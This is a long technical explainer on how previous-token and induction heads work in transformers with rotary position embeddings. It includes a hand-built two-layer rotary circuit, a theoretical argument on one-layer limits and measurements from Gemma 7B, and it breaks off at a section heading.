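# Previous-token heads and induction heads in transformers with rotary position embeddings

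## Induction heads and rotary position embeddings

An induction head is an attention head in a transformer language model that continues patterns from earlier in the text. If a token A (a word or a piece of one) was followed by a token B, and A appears again, the head raises the probability that B comes next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described these heads in two-layer models and used the models' weights to explain how they work. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 models over the course of training and argued that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, meaning the fall in a model's prediction error as it gets further into a text. Their evidence is causal for small attention-only models, where removing the heads eliminated almost all of this effect,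 but mostly correlational for large models.

An induction head depends on word order because it has to find the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current token. GPT-2 represents position by adding a trained position vector to each token's vector at the input. Llama, Pythia, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which adds nothing at the input and instead rotates vectors inside each attention head. This rules out one of the two known ways of building an induction head and changes how the other has to work.

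### Attention on one short sentence

If each word in the text "Ada Finch left because Ada" is one token, the tokens have positions 1 to 5. A good guess for the next token is "Finch".

A transformer keeps one running vector, called the residual stream, for each position. It starts as the embedding of the token at that position, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at position 5 into a score (a logit) for each possible next token. The residual stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, while a single head typically works in 64 or 128, so a head can add information to position 2 without erasing the fact that the token there is "Finch".

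Only attention heads move information between positions in a transformer. From the residual vector x_i at each position i, a head computes a query q_i = W_Q x_i, a key k_i = W_K x_i and a value v_i = W_V x_i, where the W's are learned matrices. The score from position i to position j is the dot product of q_i and k_j. A causal mask removes the scores for later positions, and a softmax turns the remaining scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head averages the values using those weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O, and adds the product to the residual stream at position i.

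Elhage and colleagues split an attention head into a QK circuit, W_Q^T W_K, which determines where the head attends, and an OV circuit, W_O W_V, which determines what it copies from there. The split is exact in the sense that, with the attention weights held fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the vectors it attends to.

### K-composition, the standard circuit

To predict "Finch", a head at position 5 should attend to position 2. But its score for position 2 depends only on the vectors at positions 5 and 2, and in the first layer the vector at position 2 contains only "Finch", with no information about the word before it. So no single head can attend from the second "Ada" to "Finch" by matching content.

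The standard circuit solves this problem with two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before. At position 2 it attends to "Ada", and its OV circuit writes a record at position 2 that the preceding token is "Ada". In the later layer, the induction head forms its query at position 5 from "Ada", and its keys use that record instead of the token's own identity. The query matches the key at position 2, so the induction head attends there and its OV circuit copies "Finch" into the prediction. In general, position j carries the identity of token j−1, and the induction head at position i compares token i with all of these records.

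Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the earlier head's output enters through the later head's keys. In Q-composition it enters through the queries. Both change where the later head attends. (There is also V-composition, through the values, which changes what the head moves; it mattered little in their small models.)

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" measures K-composition in the weights by multiplying the later head's QK matrix by the earlier head's OV matrix, dividing the Frobenius norm of the product by the norms of the two factors, and subtracting the value expected from random matrices of the same shape. In the paper's two-layer model, the induction heads used the output of one first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token and a little to the current token and the token two back. A later correction fixed a bug in the code behind the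 paper's diagram. The corrected diagram keeps the link to the previous-token head but shows two of the induction heads also reading from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the textbook two-head circuit is not quite a complete description even of the model it came from.

The simple description is nearly complete for previous-token heads, at least in small two-layer models, but less so for induction heads. In a replication described in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention scores of heads in similar models with idealised ones. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss difference that removing the previous-token head would cause. For the induction head, attending to exact A B ... A matches, and to the first token when there was no match, recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two preceding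 tokens recovered another 10%.

Olsson and colleagues also tested whether induction heads need a second layer because of the one-token shift. They changed the architecture so that each head's key mixes the current token's key with the preceding token's key, in a proportion learned for each head. One-layer models ordinarily never form induction heads, but with this change they developed in-context learning.

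### Recognising the heads

Because weights are hard to interpret in large models, Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on random tokens. The head must attend to the token that would come next if the sequence repeated (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). They use random tokens because a head could predict plausible continuations of ordinary text without induction.

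The prefix-matching score is the average attention a head gives to the induction targets in a block of 25 random tokens, repeated four times after a start-of-sequence token. The random draw excludes the most and least common tokens. The paper's appendix describes the target as the token *before* the earlier match, but the definition and the mechanism both require the token after it. The copying score, also computed from 25 random tokens, is the share of a head's total logit increase that falls on attended tokens, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

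Their previous-token score is the average attention from position i to position i−1 on ordinary training text. Taking the same average over repeated random tokens is a stricter test, because neighbouring random tokens are unrelated and only position can produce a high score.

With repeated blocks of 25 tokens, the nearest induction target is always 24 positions back, so a head that attended at that distance regardless of content would get some of the prefix-matching score. Varying the block length removes this problem. More importantly, a high score does not show which mechanism a head uses. Tom Lieberum used the behavioural test to find likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, but both models have position vectors in the residual stream, which heads could use to perform induction by another mechanism.

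### Q-composition, and why it needs position vectors

In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of what they call a pointer-arithmetic mechanism. It starts with a duplicate-token head, which attends from a token to earlier copies of the same token. In the example, this head attends from position 5 to position 1, the first "Ada", and copies that position's vector into position 5, where it serves as a pointer to position 1. A later head builds its query from the pointer, shifted forward by one position so that it matches the position vector at position 2. The head then copies "Finch" from there, as before.

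This mechanism doesn't use a previous-token head, but it needs position vectors in the residual stream at position 1, for the duplicate-token head to copy, and at position 2, for the shifted query to match. A rotary model adds no such vectors to the residual stream.

### Rotary position embedding

RoPE acts after a head has computed its queries and keys and before it takes their dot products. *Translution* (2025) explains that the input gets no position vector, and that the head rotates the queries and keys but leaves the values unchanged. RoPE itself therefore supplies no position signal for the OV circuit to pass on.

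The rotation works on pairs of coordinates. A head whose queries and keys have d coordinates groups them into d/2 pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. At position i, pair number k turns through an angle of i·f_k radians, where f_k is the rotary frequency of that pair. The query turns according to its own position and the key according to its own, so only the difference survives in the dot product:

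score(i, j) = q_i^T R_(j−i) k_j

Here i is the position that attends, j the position it attends to, and q_i and k_j are the query and key before rotation. R_(j−i) is the matrix that turns each pair k by (j−i)·f_k. (Models also divide the score by the square root of d, which changes nothing below. The letter k unavoidably does two jobs: k_j is a key vector, and the k in f_k counts pairs.) The frequencies fall off geometrically:

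f_k = b^(−2(k−1)/d), for k = 1, ..., d/2

The constant b is the rotary base, 10,000 by default in, for example, Keras' *RotaryEmbedding* layer. Written as a sum over pairs, the score becomes

score(i, j) = Σ_k |q_(i,k)| |k_(j,k)| cos((i−j)·f_k − φ_k)

where the two lengths belong to pair k of the query and of the key, and φ_k is the angle by which the key is ahead of the query before any rotation. *Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* (2021) derives the same thing for one pair with complex numbers and then extends it to d/2 pairs. Rotation leaves the lengths alone, as *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes, so position enters only through the cosine.

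Implementations differ in which coordinates they pair. The usual formula pairs neighbouring coordinates, while the version in *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) splits the vector into halves and pairs their matching entries. The mathematics is the same, but anyone reading frequencies off a model's weights has to know which convention the model uses.

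With d = 64 and b = 10,000, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and completes a full turn in a little over 6 tokens, while the slowest takes about 47,000. A pair contributes most at the distance where (i−j)·f_k equals φ_k, so it contributes most at the previous token when the key is ahead of the query by exactly f_k. For the fastest pair, the cosine is then 1 at distance 1 and 0.54 at distances 0 and 2, but it rises back to 0.96 at distance 7 because the pair has almost completed a turn. The next pair, which turns by 0.75 radians per token, has a cosine of −0.21 at distance 7 when it is also tuned to the previous token. With equal weights, the two pairs add up to 0.75 at distance 7, against 2 at distance 1. Several fast pairs together can therefore single out one distance where any one of them would be ambiguous. The slowest pair is no use for picking out the previous token, since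 its cosine differs between distances 1 and 2 by only about one part in a hundred million. That makes it suitable for matching by content, where distance should not matter.

### The other schemes, and what the original models used

*The What, Why, and How of Context Length Extension Techniques* (2024) divides position schemes into absolute ones, which add position information to the token representations, and relative ones, which put it into the attention mechanism. For induction heads, this division matters less than whether a position vector reaches the residual stream and whether a head can attend by position alone.

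| Scheme | How position enters | Position vectors in the residual stream? | Attention by position alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute embeddings (GPT-2) | A trained vector per position, added at the input | Yes | Yes |
| Sinusoids added just before queries and keys | Fixed wave-like vectors, inside each attention layer | No | Yes |
| RoPE | Rotation of queries and keys | No | Only if queries and keys have a constant part |
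| ALiBi | A penalty on each score that grows with distance, at a fixed rate per head | No | Yes, but it favours the current token over the previous one |
| NoPE | Nothing except the causal mask | No | No |

The second row shows the scheme used in the small models of the 2021–2022 circuit papers. Elhage and colleagues add sinusoidal vectors immediately before multiplying by W_Q and W_K, but not when computing the values. Olsson and colleagues use a similar variant in their small models, and state that the models they study cannot use the pointer-arithmetic route because no position information goes into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues note that rotary attention also keeps position information out of the residual stream.

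Like rotary models, and unlike GPT-2, the models in which researchers first found the standard induction circuit had no position vectors in the residual stream. The circuit's second step, in which the induction head matches the current token against each earlier position's record of the token before it, doesn't need them. On this evidence, the circuit should carry over to rotary models such as Llama and Pythia, so failing to find K-composition there would be more surprising than finding it.

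Rotary models differ from models that add position vectors in the previous-token step. When a scheme adds a position vector p_i to the content x_i, the score (x_i + p_i)^T W_Q^T W_K (x_j + p_j) contains the term p_i^T W_Q^T W_K p_j, which depends only on position. Shifting a sinusoidal position vector by one token rotates it, so W_Q^T W_K can learn that rotation and select the previous token whatever the words are. RoPE has the rotation built in, and Elhage and colleagues describe attending to a relative position as straightforward under it, but Wendler (2025) found it less straightforward in *Notes on rotary positional embeddings (RoPE)*, a set of informal research notes. The rotary score has no term for position alone, because every cosine is multiplied by the lengths of a query and a key, and its phase depends on their directions, all of which vary with the token.

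He gets around this by assuming that the residual stream contains a component with the same value at every position. W_K can then map that component to a fixed key u, with length 1 in each pair, and W_Q can map it to the same vector rotated back by one step and scaled by α. The score becomes α Σ_k cos((i−j−1)·f_k), which reaches its unique maximum, α·d/2, at distance 1. With d = 64 and the default base, the previous token scores 32α, only about 1.08α more than the tokens on either side of it, and the four fastest of the 32 pairs supply about 0.97α of that margin. A head of this kind therefore needs a large α to attend sharply to the previous token.

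### Settings that differ between rotary models

The rotary base is 10,000 by default and 500,000 in Llama 3. In a head with 128 coordinates, this increase lengthens the slowest pair's full rotation from about 54,000 tokens to about 2.6 million. The fastest pairs barely change. The first rotates 1 radian per token whatever the base, and the second slows from 0.87 to 0.81 radians per token. A larger base should therefore help matching over long distances and have little effect on attention to the previous token.

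Models also differ in how much of each head they rotate. Llama rotates every coordinate, while the Pythia models (*Pythia*, 2023) rotate 25%. In a Pythia head with 64 coordinates, 16 rotate as eight pairs (so the d in the frequency formula is 16), and a match in the other 48 counts the same at any distance. An induction head can use those 48 to compare tokens without interference from position. A fully rotated head can only approximate this by using its slowest pairs, as Wendler points out, and it keeps a slight bias towards recent tokens.

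Qwen2.5, unlike Llama, adds a trained constant vector (a bias) to its queries and another to its keys. These biases provide the constant part that previous-token attention needs, so a Qwen2.5 head can attend by position without needing a constant from the residual stream.

Llama 3 also uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Each head has its own W_Q and W_O, but all heads in a group share W_K and W_V. A previous-token head therefore uses the same keys as the other heads in its group, and any information that an earlier head's output adds to those keys is available to the whole group.

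### Three open points

A rotary model can in principle attend to the previous token using a constant component and a few fast pairs, but training may find a different solution. The constant could come from a bias or from something that most token vectors have in common.

In the standard account, the previous-token head copies the identity of token j−1, which must fit through a value vector of perhaps 128 dimensions. Wendler asks how this can work when Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and more recent models have over 100,000, and whether one head copies every token or several heads divide the vocabulary between them.

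In K-composition with rotary embeddings, the record passes through W_K and then through a rotation that depends on its distance from the induction head. A 2025 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series of interpretability papers, makes the general point that rotary embeddings change the linear map behind the attention score according to position. The single QK matrix, W_Q^T W_K, is replaced by a different matrix for each distance, W_Q^T R_(j−i) W_K. A record that W_K maps to fast-rotating pairs might therefore match well at 10 tokens and badly at 13. For the circuit to work at any distance, the induction head has to read the record through slow-rotating pairs or unrotated coordinates. This is most necessary for retrieval heads, which attend to the passage a model is copying out of a long context.

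## A two-layer rotary transformer built by hand

Two rotary attention heads, one in each of two layers, are enough for induction, and with a small vocabulary every weight is easy to write down. The model below has no feed-forward layers. Its input is a start marker at position 0, followed by "Ada Finch left because Ada" at positions 1 to 5.

The residual stream needs 16 coordinates. Five identify the token at each position (one for the marker and one for each of the four different words), five record the previous token, five hold the prediction, and the last always equals 1. At the input, each position has a 1 in the coordinate for its token and in the constant coordinate, and zeros elsewhere. Each head has 128 dimensions, grouped into 64 rotary pairs, and the rotary base is 10,000. The three fastest pairs turn by 1, 0.866 and 0.750 radians per token, and the slowest by 0.000115.

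### Attending to the previous token

The first head uses Wendler's recipe of a constant key and a query turned back by one step. W_K and W_Q both read only the constant coordinate, and A is the multiplier on the query. (A is a number here, not a token, and already includes the division by √128.) The score for a token r positions back is

score(r) = Σ_k A cos(f_k (r − 1))

where the sum runs over the pairs in use. The table gives the sum of cosines, before multiplication by A, for three choices of pairs. Its last two rows give the A that puts 99% of the attention on the previous token.

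| Distance r | Fastest pair only | Three fastest pairs | All 64 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current token) | 0.54 | 1.92 | 62.1 |
| 1 (previous token) | 1.00 | 3.00 | 64.0 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.92 | 62.1 |
| 4 | −0.99 | −2.47 | 52.2 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 1.21 | 47.1 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 2.24 | 46.8 |
| 51 | 0.96 | 2.72 | 35.0 |
| A needed, 20-token text | 115 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| A needed, 60-token text | about 29,000 | 17 | 2.8 |

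The fastest pair alone has a false match at distance 7, where it scores 0.96 out of 1. Adding the second and third pairs weakens this match to 1.21 out of 3, compared with 1.92 at distances 0 and 2. But the three pairs together have another false match at distance 8, with a score of 2.24, because the second pair has almost completed a turn there and the other two are not far enough out of alignment to cancel it.

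To find A, let g(r) be the amount by which the sum at distance r falls short of the sum at distance 1. The softmax gives the previous token a weight of

1 / (1 + Σ_(r≠1) exp(−A g(r)))

so 99% attention requires the exponentials to add up to no more than 1/99. In a 20-token text, three pairs achieve this with A = 6.4, and most of the remaining 1% goes to distance 8. In a 60-token text the largest threat is distance 51, where all three pairs come close to a whole number of turns together, and A has to rise to 17. A single pair does far worse, because after 44 steps it has made seven turns almost exactly, and only an enormous A can separate distance 45 from distance 1.

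If the head uses all 64 pairs, only the two neighbours of the previous token score close to it. Every other distance scores lower by more than 6, so A = 2.8 is enough in a text of 20 tokens or of several thousand. Using all 64 is wasteful, because the slow pairs add nearly the same amount to every nearby score, and adding the same amount to all scores doesn't change the softmax. The ten fastest pairs provide 94% of the margin over the neighbours. With only those ten, A has to be about 3 for either text length in the table, and the query and key can be much smaller than with all 64.

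*Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for any fixed maximum length, a rotary head of this kind can come as close to perfect previous-token attention as desired. Wendler ran his version, which has 32 pairs, on 20 tokens with multipliers of 1, 10 and 100. He remarks that previous-token heads in real models usually look like the one with 100. If his code includes the usual division by √64, these multipliers correspond to A = 0.125, 1.25 and 12.5. By the formula above, a multiplier of 10 would then put only about two thirds of the attention on the previous token, and a multiplier of 100 practically all of it.

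W_Q and W_K each read a single coordinate, so each has rank one. Wendler suggested using this property to find position-only heads in trained models. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) reports that heads in trained models that attend at a fixed distance have nearly rank-one queries and keys, and that their fast and middle pairs add up at that distance. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) also links previous-token heads in Pythia and Llama to the fast pairs, though the correlations are moderate.

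### What the first head writes

The head's value matrix reads the five token coordinates, and its output matrix writes the result into the five record coordinates. With three pairs and A = 6.4, position 2 gets a record that is 99.8% "Ada", 0.1% "Finch" and 0.1% start marker. Its token coordinate for "Finch" is unchanged.

The separate coordinates matter because position 2 now contains two token identities, and the next layer has to distinguish them. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes the same step in a construction with added position vectors. Its previous-token head maps a token's embedding to a new direction, W_O W_V times the embedding, and its induction head learns to match the original direction with the new one. The new direction doesn't need to resemble the original, as long as the induction head's weights match the two.

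RoPE does not rotate the values, and the input contains no position vector, so the record at position 2 would be the same if the sentence began 500 tokens later, provided the neighbouring tokens were the same and the attention equally sharp. The record at position 1 does show that this is the first word, but only because it contains the identity of the start marker.

In GPT-2 the residual stream at position j−1 starts as a token vector plus a position vector p_(j−1). A first-layer head that copies from there writes

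W_OV (token_(j−1) + p_(j−1)) = W_OV token_(j−1) + W_OV p_(j−1)

where W_OV = W_O W_V. Unless W_OV happens to map position vectors to zero, the record carries the position along with the word. That second term is the pointer that Q-composition needs, and the rotary record has no counterpart to it. *Induction heads*, an illustrated online guide to the circuit, points out that a transformer without position vectors in its residual stream might work out positions for itself and write them there. The pointer-arithmetic route would then be open again, but the guide's author knew of no evidence that induction heads form in this way.

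### The composed score

In the second layer, the vector at position j is approximately x_j + W_OV x_(j−1), where x_j is the input embedding and W_OV belongs to the first head. The second head compares this vector with the corresponding one at position i, so its score expands into four terms. One compares the two tokens themselves and would favour earlier copies of the current token. Another compares token i−1 with token j, and a third compares token i−1 with token j−1. The term that performs induction compares the current token with the record:

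x_i^T W_Q^T R_(j−i) W_K W_OV x_(j−1)

W_Q and W_K belong to the second head. Reading the term from right to left, the first head copies token j−1 into the record at position j, W_K maps the record to a key, and the rotation turns that key by an angle that depends on j−i. The last step takes the dot product of the rotated key and the query for token i. In the hand-built model, the other three terms are zero because W_Q reads only token coordinates and W_K reads only record coordinates. Trained heads don't necessarily separate the coordinates this way and may use several of the terms at once.

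The rotation depends on the distance to the record, not the distance to the earlier "Ada". From position 5, the record is 3 positions back and the earlier "Ada" is 4 back. The first layer has already made the one-step shift, so the second head doesn't need to turn its query. Its score needs to be the same at any distance.

Suppose that W_Q sends the token "Ada" to one direction in a rotary pair, with length B, and W_K sends the record "Ada" to the same direction, with length 1. (B, like A, includes the division by √128.) Their match scores B cos(f_k (i−j)). How well it survives depends on the pair:

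| Distance to the record | Fastest pair | Slowest pair, base 10,000 | Slowest pair, base 500,000 | Unrotated coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.99 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 10 | −0.84 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | −0.95 | 0.404 | 1.000 | 1 |

In the fastest pair, an exact match strongly raises the attention score of a position 6 tokens back and strongly lowers that of one 3 or 10 tokens back. Rotating the query in advance could correct the score at one of these distances, but would make it worse at others. The slowest pair loses less than 1% of the match score at 1,000 tokens. With the default base, it loses more than half at 10,000 tokens, and its contribution becomes negative past about 13,600. Llama 3's larger base removes this problem at that range, and Pythia's unrotated coordinates remove it at every range.

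*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) measures this contrast using only a head's weights. At each distance, it splits the head's QK matrix into a fixed part, W_Q^T W_K, and a part that changes with distance, W_Q^T (R − I) W_K, where R is the rotation for that distance and I is the identity matrix. The measure, ρ, is the squared size of the changing part divided by that of the fixed part, averaged over distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length. For distances up to 128, ρ is a little above 1 for the three-pair version of the first hand-built head and below 10⁻⁸ for the second, which has its five tokens in the five slowest pairs.

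Bento compared ρ with each head's induction score on repeated random tokens in SmolLM2-135M, TinyLlama-1.1B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Mistral-7B. The rank correlations were −0.74, −0.71, −0.55 and −0.59, so heads with stronger induction behaviour tended to depend less on rotation. The ten strongest induction heads were in the lowest 7% of ρ values in TinyLlama, but only in the lowest 30% in Mistral. This is a single-author workshop abstract, and ρ can't identify the circuit because any head that matches by content should have a low value, whether or not it reads a record from an earlier layer. Still, the result supports the prediction that trained induction heads do little of their matching in the fast pairs.

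### Running the circuit

In the second head, each of the five tokens has one of the five slowest pairs to itself, with "Ada" in the slowest, and B is 10. At position 5, the query for "Ada" meets these records:

| Position | Token | Main content of the record | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | start marker | 0.00 | below 0.01% |
| 1 | Ada | start marker | 0.01 | below 0.01% |
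| 2 | Finch | Ada | 9.98 | 99.98% |
| 3 | left | Finch | 0.01 | below 0.01% |
| 4 | because | left | 0.00 | below 0.01% |
| 5 | Ada | because | 0.01 | below 0.01% |

The small scores at positions 1, 3 and 5 come from the 0.1% of attention that the first head gives to each neighbour of the previous token. The second head's OV circuit multiplies the token coordinates at position 2, which represent "Finch", by 10 and copies them into the prediction coordinates. After the final softmax, "Finch" has a probability above 99.9%.

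If the weights held "Ada" in the fastest pair instead, the score at position 2 would be −9.88. The second head would spread its attention almost evenly over the other five positions and give position 2 about 0.001%. The record would still be correct, but the head could not use it at that distance.

The start marker gives the first head a previous token to attend to at position 1. Softmax attention weights must sum to one, so without the marker the head would put all its weight on position 1 itself and record that "Ada" follows "Ada". The second head would then find two matches and divide its attention equally between them, predicting "Ada" and "Finch" with equal strength.

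A similar difficulty arises when the current token has not appeared before. At position 4, "because" matches no record, so all the scores are close to zero and the second head copies a blend of everything it can attend to. Elhage and colleagues observed that induction heads in their models attend to the first token in this situation and do nothing. The hand-built model can imitate this if another slow pair adds a constant score of 5 for the start marker and the OV circuit ignores the marker. The marker then receives 97% of the attention at position 4, while at position 5 the match still receives 99.3%.

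### Longer texts and larger vocabularies

As the text grows, more non-matching positions compete with the matching one for attention. If n of them score zero, the match needs a score of ln(99n) to keep 99% of the attention, which is 11.5 for 1,000 positions and 16.1 for 100,000. The required score grows only logarithmically, and with the default base, loss of alignment in the slow pairs becomes a problem at much shorter text lengths than competition does.

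The size of the vocabulary is harder to deal with. Five words can each have their own pair of coordinates, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has to share the pairs that rotate slowly enough. If a pair must keep at least 90% of a match's score at a distance of 1,000 tokens, only 10 of the 64 pairs qualify with a base of 10,000, and 26 qualify with a base of 500,000. Different tokens then need overlapping codes, so a wrong token gets some of the score that the right one would get. Wendler calls this a rotary bottleneck, tighter than the one the head's size already imposes.

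Wendler tested the trade-off with 1,000 positions. The query at the last position matched a vector present at all 999 earlier positions, so a head that ignored distance would have attended to them equally. A head that used all its coordinates attended to them unevenly. As Wendler restricted the match to coordinate pairs that rotated more and more slowly, the attention became nearly even. Making the match less dependent on position leaves fewer coordinates to match with, so a fully rotated head has to compromise between precise matching and long reach.

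Even the slowest pair slightly favors recent text. Suppose "Ada" occurs twice before, with one record 100 tokens back and the other 1,000 back, and B is 12. The nearer record gets 52% of the attention and the farther one 48%, whereas in unrotated coordinates each would get 50%. Under the strict definition of the task that theorists use, the answer is the token after the *most recent* earlier occurrence. Neither version satisfies this definition, because the hand-built circuit averages over all the earlier occurrences.

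If token i has occurred more than once before, the model can choose between the earlier occurrences by matching more than one token. This is presumably the purpose of the heads that attend slightly further back in some of Elhage and colleagues' two-layer models. The hand-built model needs one more first-layer head, with its query rotated back by two steps so that its score in each pair is A cos(f_k (r − 2)). This head writes token j−2 into another set of coordinates at position j. The induction head can then compare token i with token j−1 and token i−1 with token j−2, and attend most strongly to the position j where both match.

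### Why rotation cannot replace the first head

A single head cannot find the earlier "Ada" and then step forward by one, because rotation measures distance from the query. The head can select the position 3 tokens back from the second "Ada", which is the right one in this sentence, but the earlier occurrence may lie at any distance, and neither the query token nor its position determines that distance. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives the basic reason, which is that B and the second A have no information in common at the start.

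Two sentences make this concrete:

- Ada Finch left because Ada
- left Finch Ada because Ada

In the first sentence, the head at position 5 should attend more to position 2 ("Finch") than to position 4 ("because"). In the second, it should do the reverse. Positions 2, 4 and 5 contain the same tokens in both sentences, and the distances between them are the same. A first-layer head therefore gives position 2 the same score in both sentences, and likewise position 4, so it favors the same position both times and is wrong in one of them. The sentences differ only at positions 1 and 3, and those tokens can influence the two scores only after an earlier layer has moved information from them.

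A one-layer model can get around this by using one head for each distance. Each head would copy the token at its distance into separate coordinates, and a large feed-forward layer would search the copies for the current token and output the token that followed it. Rotation makes such heads easy to build, but a text of 1,000 tokens would need about 1,000 of them, while the two-layer circuit needs only two heads.

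Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that some growth of this kind is unavoidable. If a one-layer transformer with h heads, m dimensions and p bits of precision solves the task for every text of n tokens, h·m·p must grow at least in proportion to n. Their definition allows queries, keys and values to depend on position in any way, so it covers rotary embeddings. Two layers can solve the task with a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of n.

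The proof uses the transformer to send messages. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob wants the bit at a position only he knows. They write a text together, with Alice's bits in every second position. Bob fills the positions in between with zeros, except for a question mark just before the bit he wants. The text ends with another question mark, so the correct induction output is the bit Bob wants.

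In one layer, a head's output at the last position is a weighted average of values, which splits into Alice's part and Bob's part. For each head, Alice sends Bob the averaged vector for her part and its total weight. Bob adds his own part and can then compute the transformer's output. The message takes h·m·p bits, up to a constant factor. But Alice doesn't know which bit Bob wants, so she must send at least k bits for a scheme to work for every list, and k is about half the length of the text.

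The theorem describes how the required layer size grows with input length in the worst case, and it excludes less in practice than the paper's title suggests. For a layer with 32 heads, 4,096 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, the product of the three is about two million, so the bound alone doesn't rule out one-layer induction over a few thousand tokens. The stronger reason to expect two layers in real models is that the two-layer solution is much smaller. Sanford and colleagues also report that earlier researchers had difficulty training one-layer transformers on a version of the task that two-layer transformers learned.

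The circuit needs information to move one position forward, and a previous-token head usually moves it. Olsson and colleagues' altered architecture did this without such a head by mixing each key with the preceding one. A standard rotary model has no such mixing, because rotation changes the angle of the key at position j but adds nothing from position j−1.

A rotary transformer doesn't have to compute token positions before it can attend to the previous token, so its previous-token head can be in the first layer. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) gives a three-layer construction for a transformer with no position encoding. The first layer, which includes a feed-forward network, uses the causal mask to recover each token's position and writes it into the residual stream. The second uses those positions to attend to the previous token, and the third performs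 induction.

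## Gemma 7B: fast rotations for position, slow rotations for content

The hand-built circuit finds the previous token with fast pairs and matches content with slow ones. Barbero and colleagues found signs of the same division in Gemma 7B, an open model that Google released in 2024. They studied how individual heads use rotation but did not study induction, so their results concern only parts of the circuit. Each layer of Gemma 7B has 16 heads, each with 256 coordinates, or 128 rotary pairs. The rotary base is 10,000 and the context length is about 8,000 tokens.

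### Measuring which pairs the heads use

A pair's contribution to the score is a cosine times the lengths of its query and key parts, so it can't exceed the product of those lengths. Barbero and colleagues therefore measured each pair's average length in the queries and in the keys, over ten Shakespeare quotations and all 16 heads of a layer. A pair whose length is close to zero in either can hardly affect attention at any distance.

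In every layer, the slow pairs are much longer on average than the fast ones. Long fast pairs occur mainly in the first and last layers. The value vectors, which RoPE does not rotate, don't show this pattern, so rotation is the likely cause. Barbero and colleagues argue that a small shift in position changes a fast pair's contribution so much that it acts like noise, so training shrinks it. The distribution of lengths was nearly the same for Italian, Chinese, Python code and arithmetic.

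Llama 3.1 8B, with a base of 500,000, also has its longest pairs among the slowest ones. They begin around pair 40 of 64, which turns at about 0.00027 radians per token by the frequency formula (the paper gives 0.0001). Gemma's begin at about 0.0006, a similar speed even though Llama's base is 50 times larger. The larger base puts more of Llama's pairs in this slow range, roughly 37% compared with 20% in Gemma.

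Length only sets an upper limit on how much a pair of dimensions can contribute to an attention score, though. A long query and a long key at right angles contribute nothing, and a pair that adds the same amount to every score doesn't affect attention. Removing frequencies and observing what changes is a more direct test, and later studies did this for fixed-distance heads and retrieval heads.

### The previous-token head in the first layer

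Two of the 16 heads in Gemma's first layer have unusually long fast pairs. Head 8 is a previous-token head. Head 5 attends from each token to itself, whatever the token is. Barbero and colleagues don't know why the model learned head 5, which acts like an extra residual connection, and suggest it may be a training "bug". The last layers of Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B contain similar heads.

In the ideal construction, the query and key line up perfectly at the chosen distance, and the score reaches its upper bound. Head 5's scores were about 70% to 80% of the bound. Over seven tokens, head 8's score for the previous token was only 18% to 45% of the bound, but it was still at least 10.6 higher than the score for the current token. After the softmax, the previous token therefore got at least about 40,000 times as much attention as the current one.

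Barbero and colleagues describe what Gemma learned as strikingly similar to their construction, but the numbers for head 8 fit it only loosely. In the ideal version, the cosine of every pair is at least 0.54 at distance 0. With keys of similar length, the current token should then score more than half as much as the previous one. In head 8 it scores less than a quarter as much, so something else must lower its score. A slow pair may subtract about the same amount from nearly every score, which would change these ratios but barely affect attention.

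### Why one head needs a position signal

Without a position encoding, a first-layer head could not do what head 8 does. Suppose the text is a start marker followed by "Ada Ada". Both copies of "Ada" have the same residual vector and therefore the same key. At the second copy, the head gives both the same score, so neither can receive more than half of the attention. Barbero and colleagues use this argument to prove that a single NoPE head can't reliably attend to the previous token or to the current one.

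The copies of a token don't have to be next to each other. In "Ada Finch left because Ada Finch", the head at the last word should attend to the second "Ada", but the first "Ada" gets the same score. Induction depends on repeated tokens, so the circuit normally handles inputs like this counterexample.

The proof applies only to a single head considered in isolation. After one layer, the two copies can have different vectors because the causal mask lets the second attend to more text, and the three-layer construction without position encoding relies on these differences. But Gemma 7B has a previous-token head in its first layer, where only the rotation distinguishes the copies.

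With RoPE, a head can also give its highest score to any other distance r, if its key is the query turned forward by r steps instead of one. Barbero and colleagues prove that this maximum is unique, because a whole number of steps never adds up to an exact whole number of turns. Other distances may still score almost as high, as in the hand-built head.

### Whether RoPE makes attention fade with distance

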